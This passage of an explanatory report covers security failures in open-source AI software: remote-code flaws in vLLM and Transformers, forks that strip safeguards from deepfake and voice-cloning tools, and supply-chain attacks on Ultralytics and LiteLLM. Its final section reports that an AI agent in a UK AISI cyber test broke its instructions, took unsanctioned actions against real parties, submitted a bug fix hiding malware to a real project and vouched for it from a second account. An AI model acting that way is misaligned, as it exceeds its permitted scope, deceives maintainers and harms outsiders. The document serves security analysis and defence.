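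Users of older versions may also have trouble installing the fix. Version 0.42.0 dropped support for Python 3.10, so anyone still on Python 3.10 has to upgrade Python before installing 0.42.1. PyTorch 2.6 caused a similar problem when it combined a security fix with a default that stopped some people's files from loading.

### Three flaws in vLLM

vLLM has its own code for each model design it supports, and its maintainers have had to repair the remote code setting three times.

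The first flaw, CVE-2025-66448, was in a file written for NVIDIA's Nemotron models that accept both images and text. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-66448*, the file's configuration class did not check the user's setting before calling a Transformers function that fetches and runs custom code. The maintainers removed the flaw by deleting the file.

The second flaw was in code that all models share. While working out which design a model used, vLLM ran the custom code that each entry in the configuration's `auto_map` list pointed to. It did this as the server started, regardless of the user's remote code setting. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until 0.14.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail*. Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* credits the discovery to bugbunny.ai and links to the fix, pull request 32194. The advisory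 came out on 21 January 2026 with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026).

Neither repair touched two lines in other model files, one for Nemotron and one for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Nemotron line built the part of the model that handles pictures:

```
AutoModel.from_config(config.vision_config, trust_remote_code=True)
```

The Kimi line did the same for the code that prepares images for the model. Both passed a fixed `True` to Hugging Face's library instead of the user's setting. vLLM could therefore run remote code even when an administrator started it with `--trust-remote-code=False`. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) explains that the two earlier fixes missed these lines because they were on different code paths.

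vLLM reads a model's configuration to choose which design to use, and the attacker writes that configuration. An attacker could therefore label a hostile repository as a Nemotron model, regardless of its name and description. Although few people used these two models, a line in one obscure file exposed everyone who loaded models from strangers in vLLM.

OSV lists 15 affected releases, from 0.10.1 to 0.17.1. Seven came out with or after the January repair. The project reserved a CVE number for the new flaw on 24 February, so it presumably knew about the flaw by then, and published the record on 26 March, according to Lutra Security's copy of the record (2026). Version 0.18.0 contains the repair, which was made in pull request 36192, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. The advisory recommends passing on the user's own setting in both files and showing a clear error if a component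 needs custom code that the user hasn't allowed.

Red Hat, which ships vLLM to its own customers, also had to respond, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) lists several of its notices. In May the same two lines received a second CVE number. The new entry, carried in *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes them as path traversal, a different kind of flaw in which an attacker reaches files outside a permitted folder. It also calls the flaw an incomplete fix of the previous two. That description is fair, because by January a search of the repository for `trust_remote_code=True` would have found at least one of the lines in seconds.

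### Why a reviewer would accept the line

The advisories do not name the contributors of the two files or describe the reviews. Nothing in the advisories suggests bad intent, and the code makes an innocent explanation likely.

A contributor might add a model whose image component depends on a Python file in the model's repository. With the setting at `False`, the component doesn't load. The contributor changes it to `True`, perhaps copying the publisher's own instructions, and the model works. The reviewer then checks whether vLLM gives the same answers as the original program, how fast it runs and whether it fits in memory. The contribution passes all of these checks, but if the setting were `False`, the reviewer would see the model fail.

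Users would not notice or report the problem either. If someone has turned remote code off and loads one of these models, it starts normally when it should stop with an error.

The vLLM case differs from the hypothetical pull request in the first section, which proposed turning off the screening of images. That pull request was about the safeguard, so a reviewer who disliked the change could argue against it. In vLLM, the safeguard's code stayed the same and the documentation still described it correctly, but a new file elsewhere in the repository did not use it. The pull request that added the file was presumably about supporting a model, so an expert on vLLM's security would have had no particular reason to open it.

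Busy reviewers of new models are only part of the problem. That explanation fits the hardcoded lines best, and it may also fit the first vLLM flaw, which was in a model's own file too. It does not fit the second vLLM flaw, which was in shared code where someone should have been considering the setting. The Diffusers flaws of spring 2026 were also in shared code.

Since version 4.49.0, Transformers has let publishers supply their own text generation method in a file that the library downloads. The loaders for configurations, models, tokenizers and image processors all require consent before fetching any code, but the loader for this feature downloaded the file and saved it to disk before requesting consent. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) lists every version up to 5.8.1 as affected.

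This is less serious than the flaws in vLLM, because the file doesn't run without consent. But it stays on the disk after the user refuses. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, warns that a later load of a trusted model could pick it up. CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026. When it published the flaw on 1 September, it had received no statement and knew of no fix.

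Transformers has separate functions for requesting consent and fetching a file. Each loader has to call them in the right order, and one of the five did not. Since the April repair, Diffusers requests consent inside the function that fetches the file, so the author of a new loader can't get the order wrong.

A user who reads the code before agreeing to run it may also end up running different code. Zaban and Shani found that some parts of Transformers check one version of a repository and then run code from a newer one if the owner has uploaded it in between. The user sees a warning, but the code runs anyway. Zaban and Shani recommend naming an exact version when loading the model, which prevents this.

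### What the remedies cost

Diffusers shows how much a project has to review. Version 0.42.0 came 17 days after 0.41.0 and added five headline models, about two a week. The release notes list 47 pull requests, including changes to tests, documentation and support for new chips. In one, a maintainer marked some of the tests for Kandinsky 6, a new video model, as expected failures so they would no longer block other work. Since 0.41.0, the project has timed its releases around new models, which gives everybody a reason to get a model merged before the release date.

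The easiest remedy is a text search that runs on every pull request and fails if library code contains `trust_remote_code=True`. It takes seconds to run and would have caught both vLLM lines. Maintainers would need to exempt examples and tests, and contributors would sometimes complain about false alarms. The search would have missed every other flaw described here, because in those cases the code left out the check or applied it to the wrong files.

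Maintainers could catch more by testing whether custom code runs with the setting off. They could make a harmless repository with a Python file that only writes a marker file to disk, load it by every route, and fail the test if the marker appears. Custom code generally runs before the weights load, so the test wouldn't need real weights or an expensive graphics processor. Most of the work would be upkeep. A vLLM test needs a plausible configuration for each model design, or the program will stop before it reaches the line that could run the custom code. Maintainers also have to think of each route, and one who had thought of loading from a local folder would probably have added a check there already.

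Moving the check to one place protects against routes nobody has thought of, provided they pass through it. vLLM would have to stop its model files from calling Hugging Face's loading functions directly and give them its own function, which reads the user's setting. That function must not take the setting as an argument, because a contributor could then write `True` again. Converting the existing model files would be tedious, and new contributors could no longer paste in a publisher's code unchanged. Some working models would also stop loading for users who had not turned on remote code, as may have happened with the Nemotron and Kimi models in version 0.18.0.

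Projects could also require a security reviewer's approval. If each review took half an hour, which is a guess, keeping up with Diffusers at the pace of version 0.42.0, which had 47 pull requests, would take a specialist about three working days every two and a half weeks. Few projects have a specialist to spare, and one who reads that many changes to documentation and tests will start to skim. Hugging Face has automated some security work. A program called hf-security-analysis contributed four changes to version 0.41.0, but all four protect the automation that tests and builds the library, not the code that loads models.

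A more realistic rule would call in the specialist only when a pull request changes the loading code or mentions `trust_remote_code`, `auto_map` or the functions that fetch custom modules. GitHub can require approval from particular people when a change touches certain files, but new model files like Kimi's would not be on the list, so a text search for those terms would have to find them. On most days the specialist would have nothing to read, and a contributor adding an ordinary model would not have to wait.

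Companies that run these libraries can limit the damage themselves. Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that mattered were "the unglamorous ones", such as restricting where a server may send data and keeping passwords off it. But a restriction on outgoing data has to be fairly strict, because the fake Llama model of November 2026 sent stolen data to Hugging Face, and a server that downloads its models from Hugging Face must be able to connect to it.

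## Face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, and the limits set by forks

An open-source licence lets anyone copy a project, delete its safeguards and publish the result as a fork, an independent copy that the original maintainers do not control. An administrator who turns off remote code in vLLM wants the setting to work, but someone who wants a fake sex video of a colleague will try to remove any safeguard that prevents it. People who maintain face-swapping tools know this, and some have concluded that putting safeguards in the code is pointless.

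### A deepfake project that refused to help with pornography

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people from a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. They do not name the project, which grew out of code an anonymous user posted on Reddit. They chose it because its leaders had taken an unusually public position on ethics. The interviewees included developers, moderators, hobbyists and professional users, and most interviews lasted about an hour.

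All 11 participants were men. According to a 2019 study the researchers cite, 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent, nearly all of it depicting famous women. One of the project's leaders posted the invitation to take part, so the sample probably overrepresents people who were on good terms with the leaders.

Many interviewees felt responsible for how the community behaved but not for what strangers did with the software. One said that blaming the project would be like blaming the people who make paint and canvas. Others thought that nothing they did would stop deepfakes from spreading. The software was probably used in an attempt to influence an election, and one leader thought the culprits would otherwise have picked a rival program.

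They also pointed to their licence, the GPL, which guarantees what the free software movement calls Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, regretted that it left the project unable to restrict anyone. Changing it now would require the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But the GPL allows maintainers to put a filter in their own version, as long as other people may remove it.

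The leaders had discussed a filter that would block pornographic material and a watermark that would identify a video as fake. They decided against such restrictions, partly because anyone could delete them. One leader also feared that a filter would backfire because users would all move to a fork with no filter, ethical rules or moderators.

Another participant thought that restrictions would stop a lot of people, because those who want to make abusive pornography mostly "just want the end result" and have little interest in how the program works. This participant expected only very good programmers to get past a restriction. That is true of people working alone, but one good programmer can publish a fork, and then everyone else only has to find it. A filter's effect therefore depends on how easily people can find the fork and keep it working, which neither side in the interviews had measured.

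The leaders restricted their help instead of the software. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornography, even if it might have been consensual, because a moderator can't tell whether a face belongs to an adult who has consented. This did not conflict with Freedom 0, since people in an open-source project don't owe anyone free labour. The bans probably had some effect, because making a convincing deepfake took skill and expensive hardware, and beginners needed advice.

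Users who expect a refusal can keep quiet about what they are making. One project leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, tried not to look, and used the reports to fix the software anyway, which also made it work better for the people making pornography.

Outside pressure had also shaped the project's ethics. Google had removed the project from search results, GitHub had put its repository behind a login page, and Discord, which hosted its chat rooms, had banned some members. One leader said that the public statements were a response to the delisting and blocking, and that GitHub made a code of conduct a condition for removing the login page. The leaders felt unfairly treated because a rival project linked to a pornographic site from its GitHub page and sent users to that site's forum for help, apparently without the same consequences.

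Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by a fault in the code from harm caused by how people use it. Open source helps with faults because anyone can read the code and find them, as happened with the two hardcoded lines in vLLM. It helps much less with harmful use, because a face-swapping program has the same code whether a film student or a blackmailer runs it. One of the researchers' proposals was that platforms such as GitHub publish rules about downstream use and enforce them consistently.

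### GitHub's rule for deepfake tools

In April 2024 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, complained that GitHub had sorely neglected its responsibility and that its lax enforcement had let projects for making sexual deepfakes multiply (NCOSE, 2024).

Later that month GitHub proposed its own rule in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), citing the year's elections and several high-profile cases of fake intimate images. The rule would ban projects built to produce such images or disinformation with synthetic media, and projects that only encourage or hint at doing so.

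GitHub followed its usual process and opened the proposal as a pull request with 30 days for public comment. In the discussion, preserved in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, a user asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion. The user objected that exempting general-purpose tools would make the rule largely ineffective, because people commonly use Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee replied that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools. GitHub argued that removing tools built for abuse would still make those tools much less available to a mass audience. One of the interviewees had made the same argument about unskilled users in support of technical restrictions.

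The maintainer of DeepFaceLab, a well-known face-swapping program, joined the discussion as iperov and reported that GitHub would remove the repository in three days. GitHub replied that it wanted the project to stay public "with a few modifications" and offered more time. Its support staff had asked iperov to remove links to mrdeepfakes.com, and GitHub said it would no longer accept links to sites that promote and distribute intimate images made without consent. The maintainer protested that the links led only to the site's forum. DeepFaceLab fits the description of the rival in the interviews, though the researchers did not name that rival.

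GitHub did not ask for changes to DeepFaceLab's code. Removing the links would separate the program from a place where people who made abusive videos could get help, and would inconvenience almost no one else. But iperov also threatened to give a new face-replacement tool only to "VIP customers" instead of publishing it, and argued that researchers would then have less material for training deepfake detectors. That would hurt those researchers, but fewer people would have the tool.

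In autumn 2025 GitHub proposed moving the rule into a separate policy and extending it to child sexual abuse material and violent extremism. The current version covers those two categories and sexual images made without consent. To judge a project, GitHub looks at its configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and at "the nature of support provided by the project maintainers". The deepfake project's leaders had considered refusing to help with pornography their only real means of influence. Such a refusal can now also count in a project's favour when GitHub decides whether to keep it.

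Disinformation is no longer on GitHub's list for tools. GitHub still forbids people to post manipulated media that is likely to mislead the public, but that rule covers the recording or picture, not the program that made it. The list for tools also omits fraud by impersonation, one of the main dangers of voice cloning.

### A request to drop a watermark

The deepfake project's leaders saw little point in a watermark that anyone could delete. Resemble AI, which sells speech software, still put one in Chatterbox, its open-source speech model that can imitate a voice from a recording. Chatterbox adds an inaudible signal called PerTh to the speech it generates, and a detection program can later use the signal to identify the speech as synthetic.

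On the model's Hugging Face page, a user named eugenc33 objected to the watermark in the thread *Watermark*, comparing it to getting a free sandwich from someone who had carved their initials into the bread. The user argued that the company should either trust its own licence or not release the model. Someone from Resemble AI answered, "if you don't like it don't use it", and added that people could use voice cloning for fraud and that the watermark would be a problem only for people who used it that way.

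The reply is curt and doesn't address the point about the licence. A company that lets people modify its software has little reason to object when they modify the watermark. Resemble AI describes removal as "explicitly against the intended use", which expresses the company's wishes but may not bind anyone. Still, eugenc33 had no right to a version without the watermark, because the licence lets users change the code but doesn't oblige the maintainers to do it for them.

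Resemble AI makes its better argument in *Chatterbox Multilingual v3 TTS with embedded watermarking for 25 languages*. Listeners can no longer reliably tell the model's speech from a real voice in most of the languages it supports, and the watermark adds very little overhead. Honest users also have little reason to remove a watermark they can't hear, unlike the Diffusers filter, which drove people away by blacking out harmless pictures. The watermark should therefore survive in most ordinary recordings, which helps platforms that want to label synthetic speech.

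The watermark is much less useful to a woman who gets a phone call in her son's cloned voice. She can't hear the watermark and is unlikely to run a detector during the call. A competent fraudster will also have removed it, and can use the public detector to check that the removal worked.

### Microsoft releases VibeVoice and withdraws it

Microsoft tried a more noticeable safeguard in VibeVoice, a speech model it released on 25 August 2025. The model can turn a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers, and can imitate a person's voice from a sample. According to *VibeVoice 1.5B*, Microsoft built in a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and an inaudible watermark. It also logged requests in scrambled form to look for patterns of abuse, though this presumably applied only to Microsoft's own service and not to copies on other people's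 computers.

A spoken disclaimer would warn a person hearing a cloned voice on the phone, but it would also interrupt every legitimate podcast, so honest users have a reason to remove it too. Microsoft released the code under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone change it. The model's information page, in the copy kept by vibevoice, describes the release as "not intended or licensed for" imitating a real person without recorded consent. The MIT licence has no such condition, so a user who read both could reasonably wonder which one applied.

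Microsoft withdrew the code within two weeks. In a notice dated 5 September in *VibeVoice* (2025), the company said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that responsible use of AI was one of its guiding principles. It did not describe the misuse, which could have been fraud, pornography, or something milder on the list of unsupported uses. Without that detail, it is hard to judge whether the withdrawal was proportionate.

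The withdrawal may have started as a pause. A copy of the repository kept by rickstaa includes an earlier version of the notice, in which Microsoft described the repository as disabled "until we are confident". By May 2026, Microsoft stated in the notice only that it had removed the speech code.

By then the code was available elsewhere. vibevoice-community (2025) had made a backup on 4 September, a day before the date on Microsoft's notice, and cited the MIT licence as the basis for its fork. The fork's maintainers later added unofficial training code that lets users adapt the model to a new voice. Voice cloning is on by default in the fork, though users can disable it with a setting. The original repository and the fork were both on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

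Other people copied the weights. Whoever posted *VibeVoice 7B*, a copy of the larger of the two original models, invited any rights holder who read the licence differently to file a copyright complaint with Hugging Face. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* combines Microsoft's weights with speech code from the community fork, so the studio's own program can download everything from one place.

Microsoft's repository is still active. In June 2026, Trendshift's *microsoft/VibeVoice* listed 55,100 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 6,100 forks. Microsoft has added a model that transcribes speech and a smaller speech model, Realtime, which starts producing speech in about 300 milliseconds. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* still offered the weights of the smaller original model in August 2026. A copy of Microsoft's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the larger one as "Disabled". The smaller model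 can also clone voices, so Microsoft still supplies a model capable of voice cloning, although it has stopped supplying the code for it.

Realtime has a stronger safeguard. Microsoft supplies a fixed set of voices in an encoded form, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asks anyone who needs another voice to contact the team. The community fork supports Realtime but cannot clone voices with it, because Microsoft did not publish the part of the model that does this. A fork's maintainers can delete a filter in minutes, but rebuilding a missing part of a model takes much more skill.

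### Who downloads the official version

Download figures give a rough idea of how much influence Microsoft kept. Hugging Face shows how often people and programs downloaded each model in the previous month. The official figures come from Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection. The figures for copies come from Mixpeek's *VibeVoice-1.5B* and from the page of aoi-ot, a user who re-uploaded the models in September 2025.

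| Model | Can clone a voice | Whose copy | Date of figure | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realtime | No | Microsoft | July 2026 | 649,000 |
| Smaller original model | Yes | Microsoft | July 2026 | 35,100 |
| Smaller original model | Yes | vibevoice-community | April 2026 | 16,000 |
| Larger original model | Yes | aoi-ot, "Large" | September 2025 | 18,200 |
| Larger original model | Yes | aoi-ot, "7B" | September 2025 | 1,410 |
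| Smaller original model | Yes | aoi-ot | September 2025 | 278 |

Where Microsoft and the community offered the same model, Microsoft's copy had about twice as many downloads, although the figures are from dates three months apart. But Microsoft no longer supplies the speech code, so many people who downloaded its weights presumably ran them with someone else's code. They trusted Microsoft as a source of files but may not have kept its disclaimer or watermark.

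Almost everyone who used aoi-ot's copies wanted the larger model, which Microsoft had withdrawn. The count of about 20,000 downloads soon after the withdrawal is strong evidence that a fork or copy can defeat a maintainer's refusal. Only one person had to upload the files, and the others needed no particular skill to download them.

Most downloads of VibeVoice speech models, however, were of Realtime, which cannot clone a voice. Its downloads were more than 12 times the two 2026 figures for the smaller original model combined. Developers probably chose it for its speed and small size rather than its safeguard, and automated systems that repeatedly download the same files may inflate the number. Even so, an app built on Realtime can't imitate a customer's relatives. That does little to stop a determined fraudster, who needs only one copy of an older model.

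The official version also gets repairs that copies may miss, so the withdrawal had a drawback. Microsoft can improve Realtime for everyone who updates it, but it can't repair the watermark in a fork it doesn't maintain. The community's maintainers now decide what happens to the original speech code, and they have worked on making it easier to adapt to new voices.

The withdrawn model has since gained support in Transformers, a much larger project. By August 2026 Eric Bezzam had adapted the larger version of the model, and users could run it before a formal release by installing the library from its latest source code. The model's information page still includes Microsoft's statement that every recording contains a disclaimer and a watermark. The sample code below that statement generates speech and saves it to a file with no visible step that adds either one, so a user would have to listen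 for the disclaimer and test for the watermark to find out whether a recording contains them.

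## The Ultralytics releases that no reviewer approved

In December 2024, people who installed the Ultralytics library got a program that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. Unlike people who installed a fork of VibeVoice, they had used the library's official page. No maintainer had merged the mining code. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) records that the code was in the package but not in the public repository.

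Ultralytics publishes the YOLO models, which find and label objects in pictures. Woodruff (2025), in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, put downloads of the Ultralytics library at about 68 million. Many add-ons for ComfyUI, a program for generating images, depend on it.

### Reviewed source and built package

Reviewers read the source code in a repository, but most users install a package, which is an archive that a build machine makes from the source. Python projects usually upload their packages to the Python Package Index (PyPI), where Python's installer downloads them. To make a package, the machine copies the source, fetches the tools it needs, often reuses files saved from earlier builds, and packs up the result. Anyone who can tamper with one of these steps can add code after the review without changing the repository.

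Ultralytics is written in Python, so a user can open the package and compare it with the source code. Someone reported a mismatch about nine hours after the first bad release. Much of PyTorch is distributed as compiled machine code, which is far harder to compare with its source.

### How the attacker reached the build

Ultralytics had a script that formatted contributors' code. It ran on GitHub's machines whenever anybody opened a pull request, and it had access to the project's credentials. It also put text chosen by the contributor into a command without making sure the computer would treat it only as text. Meta's Llama 2 scripts had a similar fault because they let users type the markers that enclose a developer's instructions.

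On 4 December an account named openimbot opened two pull requests that exploited the script. The attack worked without anyone merging them, whereas the AI agent that submitted malicious code during a UK government test in 2026 needed a maintainer to accept it. The attacker's commands copied the credentials and altered the build cache, which stores files so that build machines don't have to fetch them every time. The project's official release process then used the altered files and included the miner in the library. The first version with the miner came out 54 minutes after the second pull request.

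The attacker probably also made one change to the repository. The release script used to check that Glenn Jocher, the company's founder, had started the release. According to Woodruff, the attacker disabled this check and presumably controlled the project's bot account, which then triggered the release. Requiring a second person to approve any edit to the release script might have stopped this step.

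### Four bad versions

The times below, in UTC, come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

| Version | Published | Removed | Available for | How it reached PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Official release process |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h | Official release process |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Direct upload |
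| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Direct upload |

When a user's program created a YOLO model, the library downloaded and ran XMRig, which mines the cryptocurrency Monero. Mining takes so much processing power that people soon noticed. Google Colab, a service that runs people's code on Google's computers, suspended some users for mining, and the first of them complained within three hours of the release.

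Ultralytics removed 8.3.41 the next morning. That afternoon Jocher himself triggered the release of 8.3.42, which was meant as a fix, but ReversingLabs found that it carried the same malware. The build was still using the altered cache. Jocher then wrote that somebody seemed to have injected code into "the pypi deployment workflow itself", as quoted in TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. The company stopped automatic releases, blocked the account and released a clean version, 8.3.43.

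In the second wave, the attacker bypassed the build and uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI. They used an old API token, a long-lived upload password that Ultralytics had stopped using but never revoked. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, warned publicly about both versions at 04:00 on 7 December, but they stayed up for another six hours. Khan was "shocked" that the project had not replaced every credential straight after the first attack.

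Woodruff thought everyone had been very lucky that the attacker did something "relatively harmless and noisy". Somebody with the same access to another library's build could have removed a safeguard instead, for example by making PyTorch load model files without restrictions again. That would use no extra processing power and leave no altered line in the repository.

### The repair that lasted ten days

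Khan had reported this kind of weakness to Ultralytics almost four months earlier. The flaw was in a separate repository that holds the company's shared automation, so a reviewer of the vision library would not have seen it. The advisory of 14 August 2024, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-7x29-qqmq-v6qc* (2024), warned that an attacker could run code and steal credentials by opening a pull request from a fork. Ultralytics fixed the flaw the same day, in version 0.0.3 of the tool. A commit on 24 August, released in version 0.0.24, reintroduced it.

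No published account of the attack describes a review of that commit. There seems to have been little time for one. If Ultralytics skipped no version numbers, it put out 21 versions in ten days.

According to Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, Woodruff inferred from the flaw's return that the project had added no checks after the first repair. That is likely, because an automated check would suit this mistake well. Woodruff created zizmor, a program that scans automation scripts for such faults in a few seconds and can run on every pull request. The scanner would flag the line again, whereas a reviewer might easily forget in ten days why it looked the way it did.

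A scan is useful only if somebody acts on it. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), a survey of projects on PyPI, describes an April 2026 attack on the package elementary-data that exploited the same kind of flaw. The survey's scan had flagged the vulnerable line three weeks earlier.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

Developers use LiteLLM to call many companies' language models through one interface. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it, again bypassing code review. They started with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run during their builds. Projects often specify which version of such a tool to run with a tag, a label like "version 2" that anyone who controls the tool's repository can move to different code. The attackers moved 75 of Trivy's 76 tags to code that stole credentials. They obtained LiteLLM's upload token for PyPI through Trivy.

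The malware ran during installation, collected passwords, keys and files, and sent them to the attackers, who could use them to break into other projects. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The first malware report arrived after 79 minutes. PyPI blocked LiteLLM much faster than Ultralytics had removed 8.3.41, partly because 13 users reported the malware using a button that PyPI had added in 2024.

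Many of the victims had not decided to upgrade. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version each time. Willison reported that Daniel Hnyk had counted 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which had no version restrictions that would have excluded the bad releases.

### What each defence proves

Ultralytics already used two of the defences that PyPI recommends. One was trusted publishing, which replaces the stored token with a credential that GitHub issues to one named script in one named repository. The credential soon expires, so a thief has little time to use it. It shows PyPI where an upload came from, but not whether somebody tampered with the build beforehand, so PyPI accepted the first two bad versions. Trusted publishing would have prevented the second wave if the project had also revoked the old token.

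Two later attacks again show what trusted publishing can and cannot prevent. In April 2026 an attacker used a leaked long-lived token to publish a malicious version of lightning, the package that contains PyTorch Lightning. The PyPI survey concludes that trusted publishing alone would have stopped this attack. In May, attackers altered a build cache, took a still-valid short-lived credential from the build machine's memory, and used it to publish malicious packages, including one of Mistral's.

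The other defence was signed provenance. PyPI stores an attestation, a signed record of which script and which commit produced a package. In the project's security advisory, Jocher called the attack sophisticated and wrote that it "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff disputed both points, arguing that the attacker had used a ready-made script against a well-known type of weakness, and that Ultralytics' release process had produced valid signatures, which PyPI had correctly verified. Woodruff's employer helped build the signing system, so this was partly a defence of its own work, but the signatures are in a public log and support Woodruff's account.

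PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the signatures tied the first two versions to the official release process, so the malicious code must have entered through the source or during the build. The last two versions had no signatures and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token. Python's installer did not check for signatures, so it installed all four versions as usual.

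A project can also fix the version of each build tool by identifying it with a hash, a long number calculated from the exact contents of a commit, instead of a tag. Moving Trivy's tags had no effect on projects that had done this. The hash can confirm that a tool hasn't changed since somebody chose it, but not that it was safe then. A tool with a fixed version may also fetch other code whose version isn't fixed. This defence would not have protected Ultralytics in the first wave, because the flaw was in its own tool, and fixing the version after 24 August would only have preserved the flaw.

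Building releases from scratch, as PyTorch does, would have stopped the first wave most directly, because there would have been no saved files to alter. It makes releases slower, but the delay is acceptable for a project that publishes once a day or less.

Users can protect themselves without depending on the maintainers by telling the installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. None of the malicious versions of Ultralytics or LiteLLM stayed available that long. This relies on somebody else finding the malware first, though security researchers who scan new uploads can do that without waiting for users to be harmed. The delay also applies to security fixes, so it would have done more harm than good for anyone waiting for the fix in PyTorch 2.6. PyPI therefore advises users to combine the delay with a tool that lets security updates through.

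Most maintainers had not adopted the basic protections by May 2026. The survey found that only 22 per cent of the roughly 56,000 GitHub repositories using the standard tool for publishing to PyPI had moved to trusted publishing. Among the surveyed repositories that used outside build tools, 91 per cent had at least one without a fixed version. Publicity helped for a while, as the number of references without a fixed version in PyPI's most heavily used packages fell from 7,446 to 6,320 in April, when the attacks were in the news, and then rose to 6,406 by 11 May.

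### How Diffusers changed its releases

Diffusers replaced its release process in pull request 13329, which a maintainer opened in the week of the LiteLLM attack. The aim was to match the process in Transformers, according to the description by sayakpaul (2026), in *[ci] simplify release workflow*, which does not mention LiteLLM. Diffusers had been uploading its packages with a stored username and password. The new process uses trusted publishing and requires approval from one of three named maintainers before each upload.

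The maintainer also set PyPI to accept only uploads that have passed this approval step. Projects can easily forget that setting, and PyPI noticed while investigating Ultralytics that it didn't warn projects that had. The new process builds the package in one job and uploads it in another, so a hijacked build tool never runs in the same job as the upload credential, though it could still alter the package. The change went into version 0.38.0, the same release that moved the consent check for remote code.

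Diffusers' maintainers also pinned their build tools to specific versions for that release. They had to do this again for versions 0.41.0 and 0.42.0, presumably because later changes had added new tools or new references to old ones. Two of the repairs that Hugging Face's security program made for 0.41.0 are listed as follow-ups to specific earlier changes in the release notes on Releasebot. In one case, a maintainer edited an automation script in pull request 14798, and the program hardened it in pull request 14800. Ultralytics needed a follow-up like this in August 2024. Hugging Face's program also narrowed the permissions of each automated job, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking into one.

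The approval step would stop a stolen bot account from publishing on its own, which is probably how 8.3.41 was released. It would not have stopped 8.3.42, because Jocher started that release and would also have approved it. To catch a release like that, an approver would have to open the package and compare it with the source, which the pull request does not require. A script could make the comparison, at least for the Python files that make up most of Diffusers.

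PyPI verified the signatures on Diffusers 0.43.0 on 12 November 2026. On the package's page, PyPI confirms that the files came from the project's own release process, but says it is "not a service for auditing" packages. A signature on version 0.42.0 would have been just as valid, even though that version's source code contained a flaw, which reviewers could have seen, that let a model's publisher run code without the user's consent.

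## The AI agent that submitted malicious code during a UK government test

An attacker who can't tamper with a release the way the Ultralytics attacker did has to get harmful code past a maintainer. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to do this during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted a working bug fix with hidden malware to a real open-source project, then used a second account to vouch for its own code. The maintainer rejected the change.

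### How the institute set up the test

AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs in total. The institute left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Until then, it had not been clear to the institute that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

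In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single agent.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3 per cent). The two rates may not be comparable. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that the institute had not shown that the models worked under matching conditions.

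Some of the institute's instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network, so an agent that obeyed them could not finish the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in seven of ten such runs. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the two most serious Mythos 5 runs both had this error. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

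### The project it chose

In the most serious run, the agent searched GitHub for words connected with the fictional network. One repository's name matched, which led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the network's records. Both matches were coincidences. The agent concluded that a computer inside the test network would automatically install the second developer's software, so a malicious release would give the agent access, but no computer there used the software.

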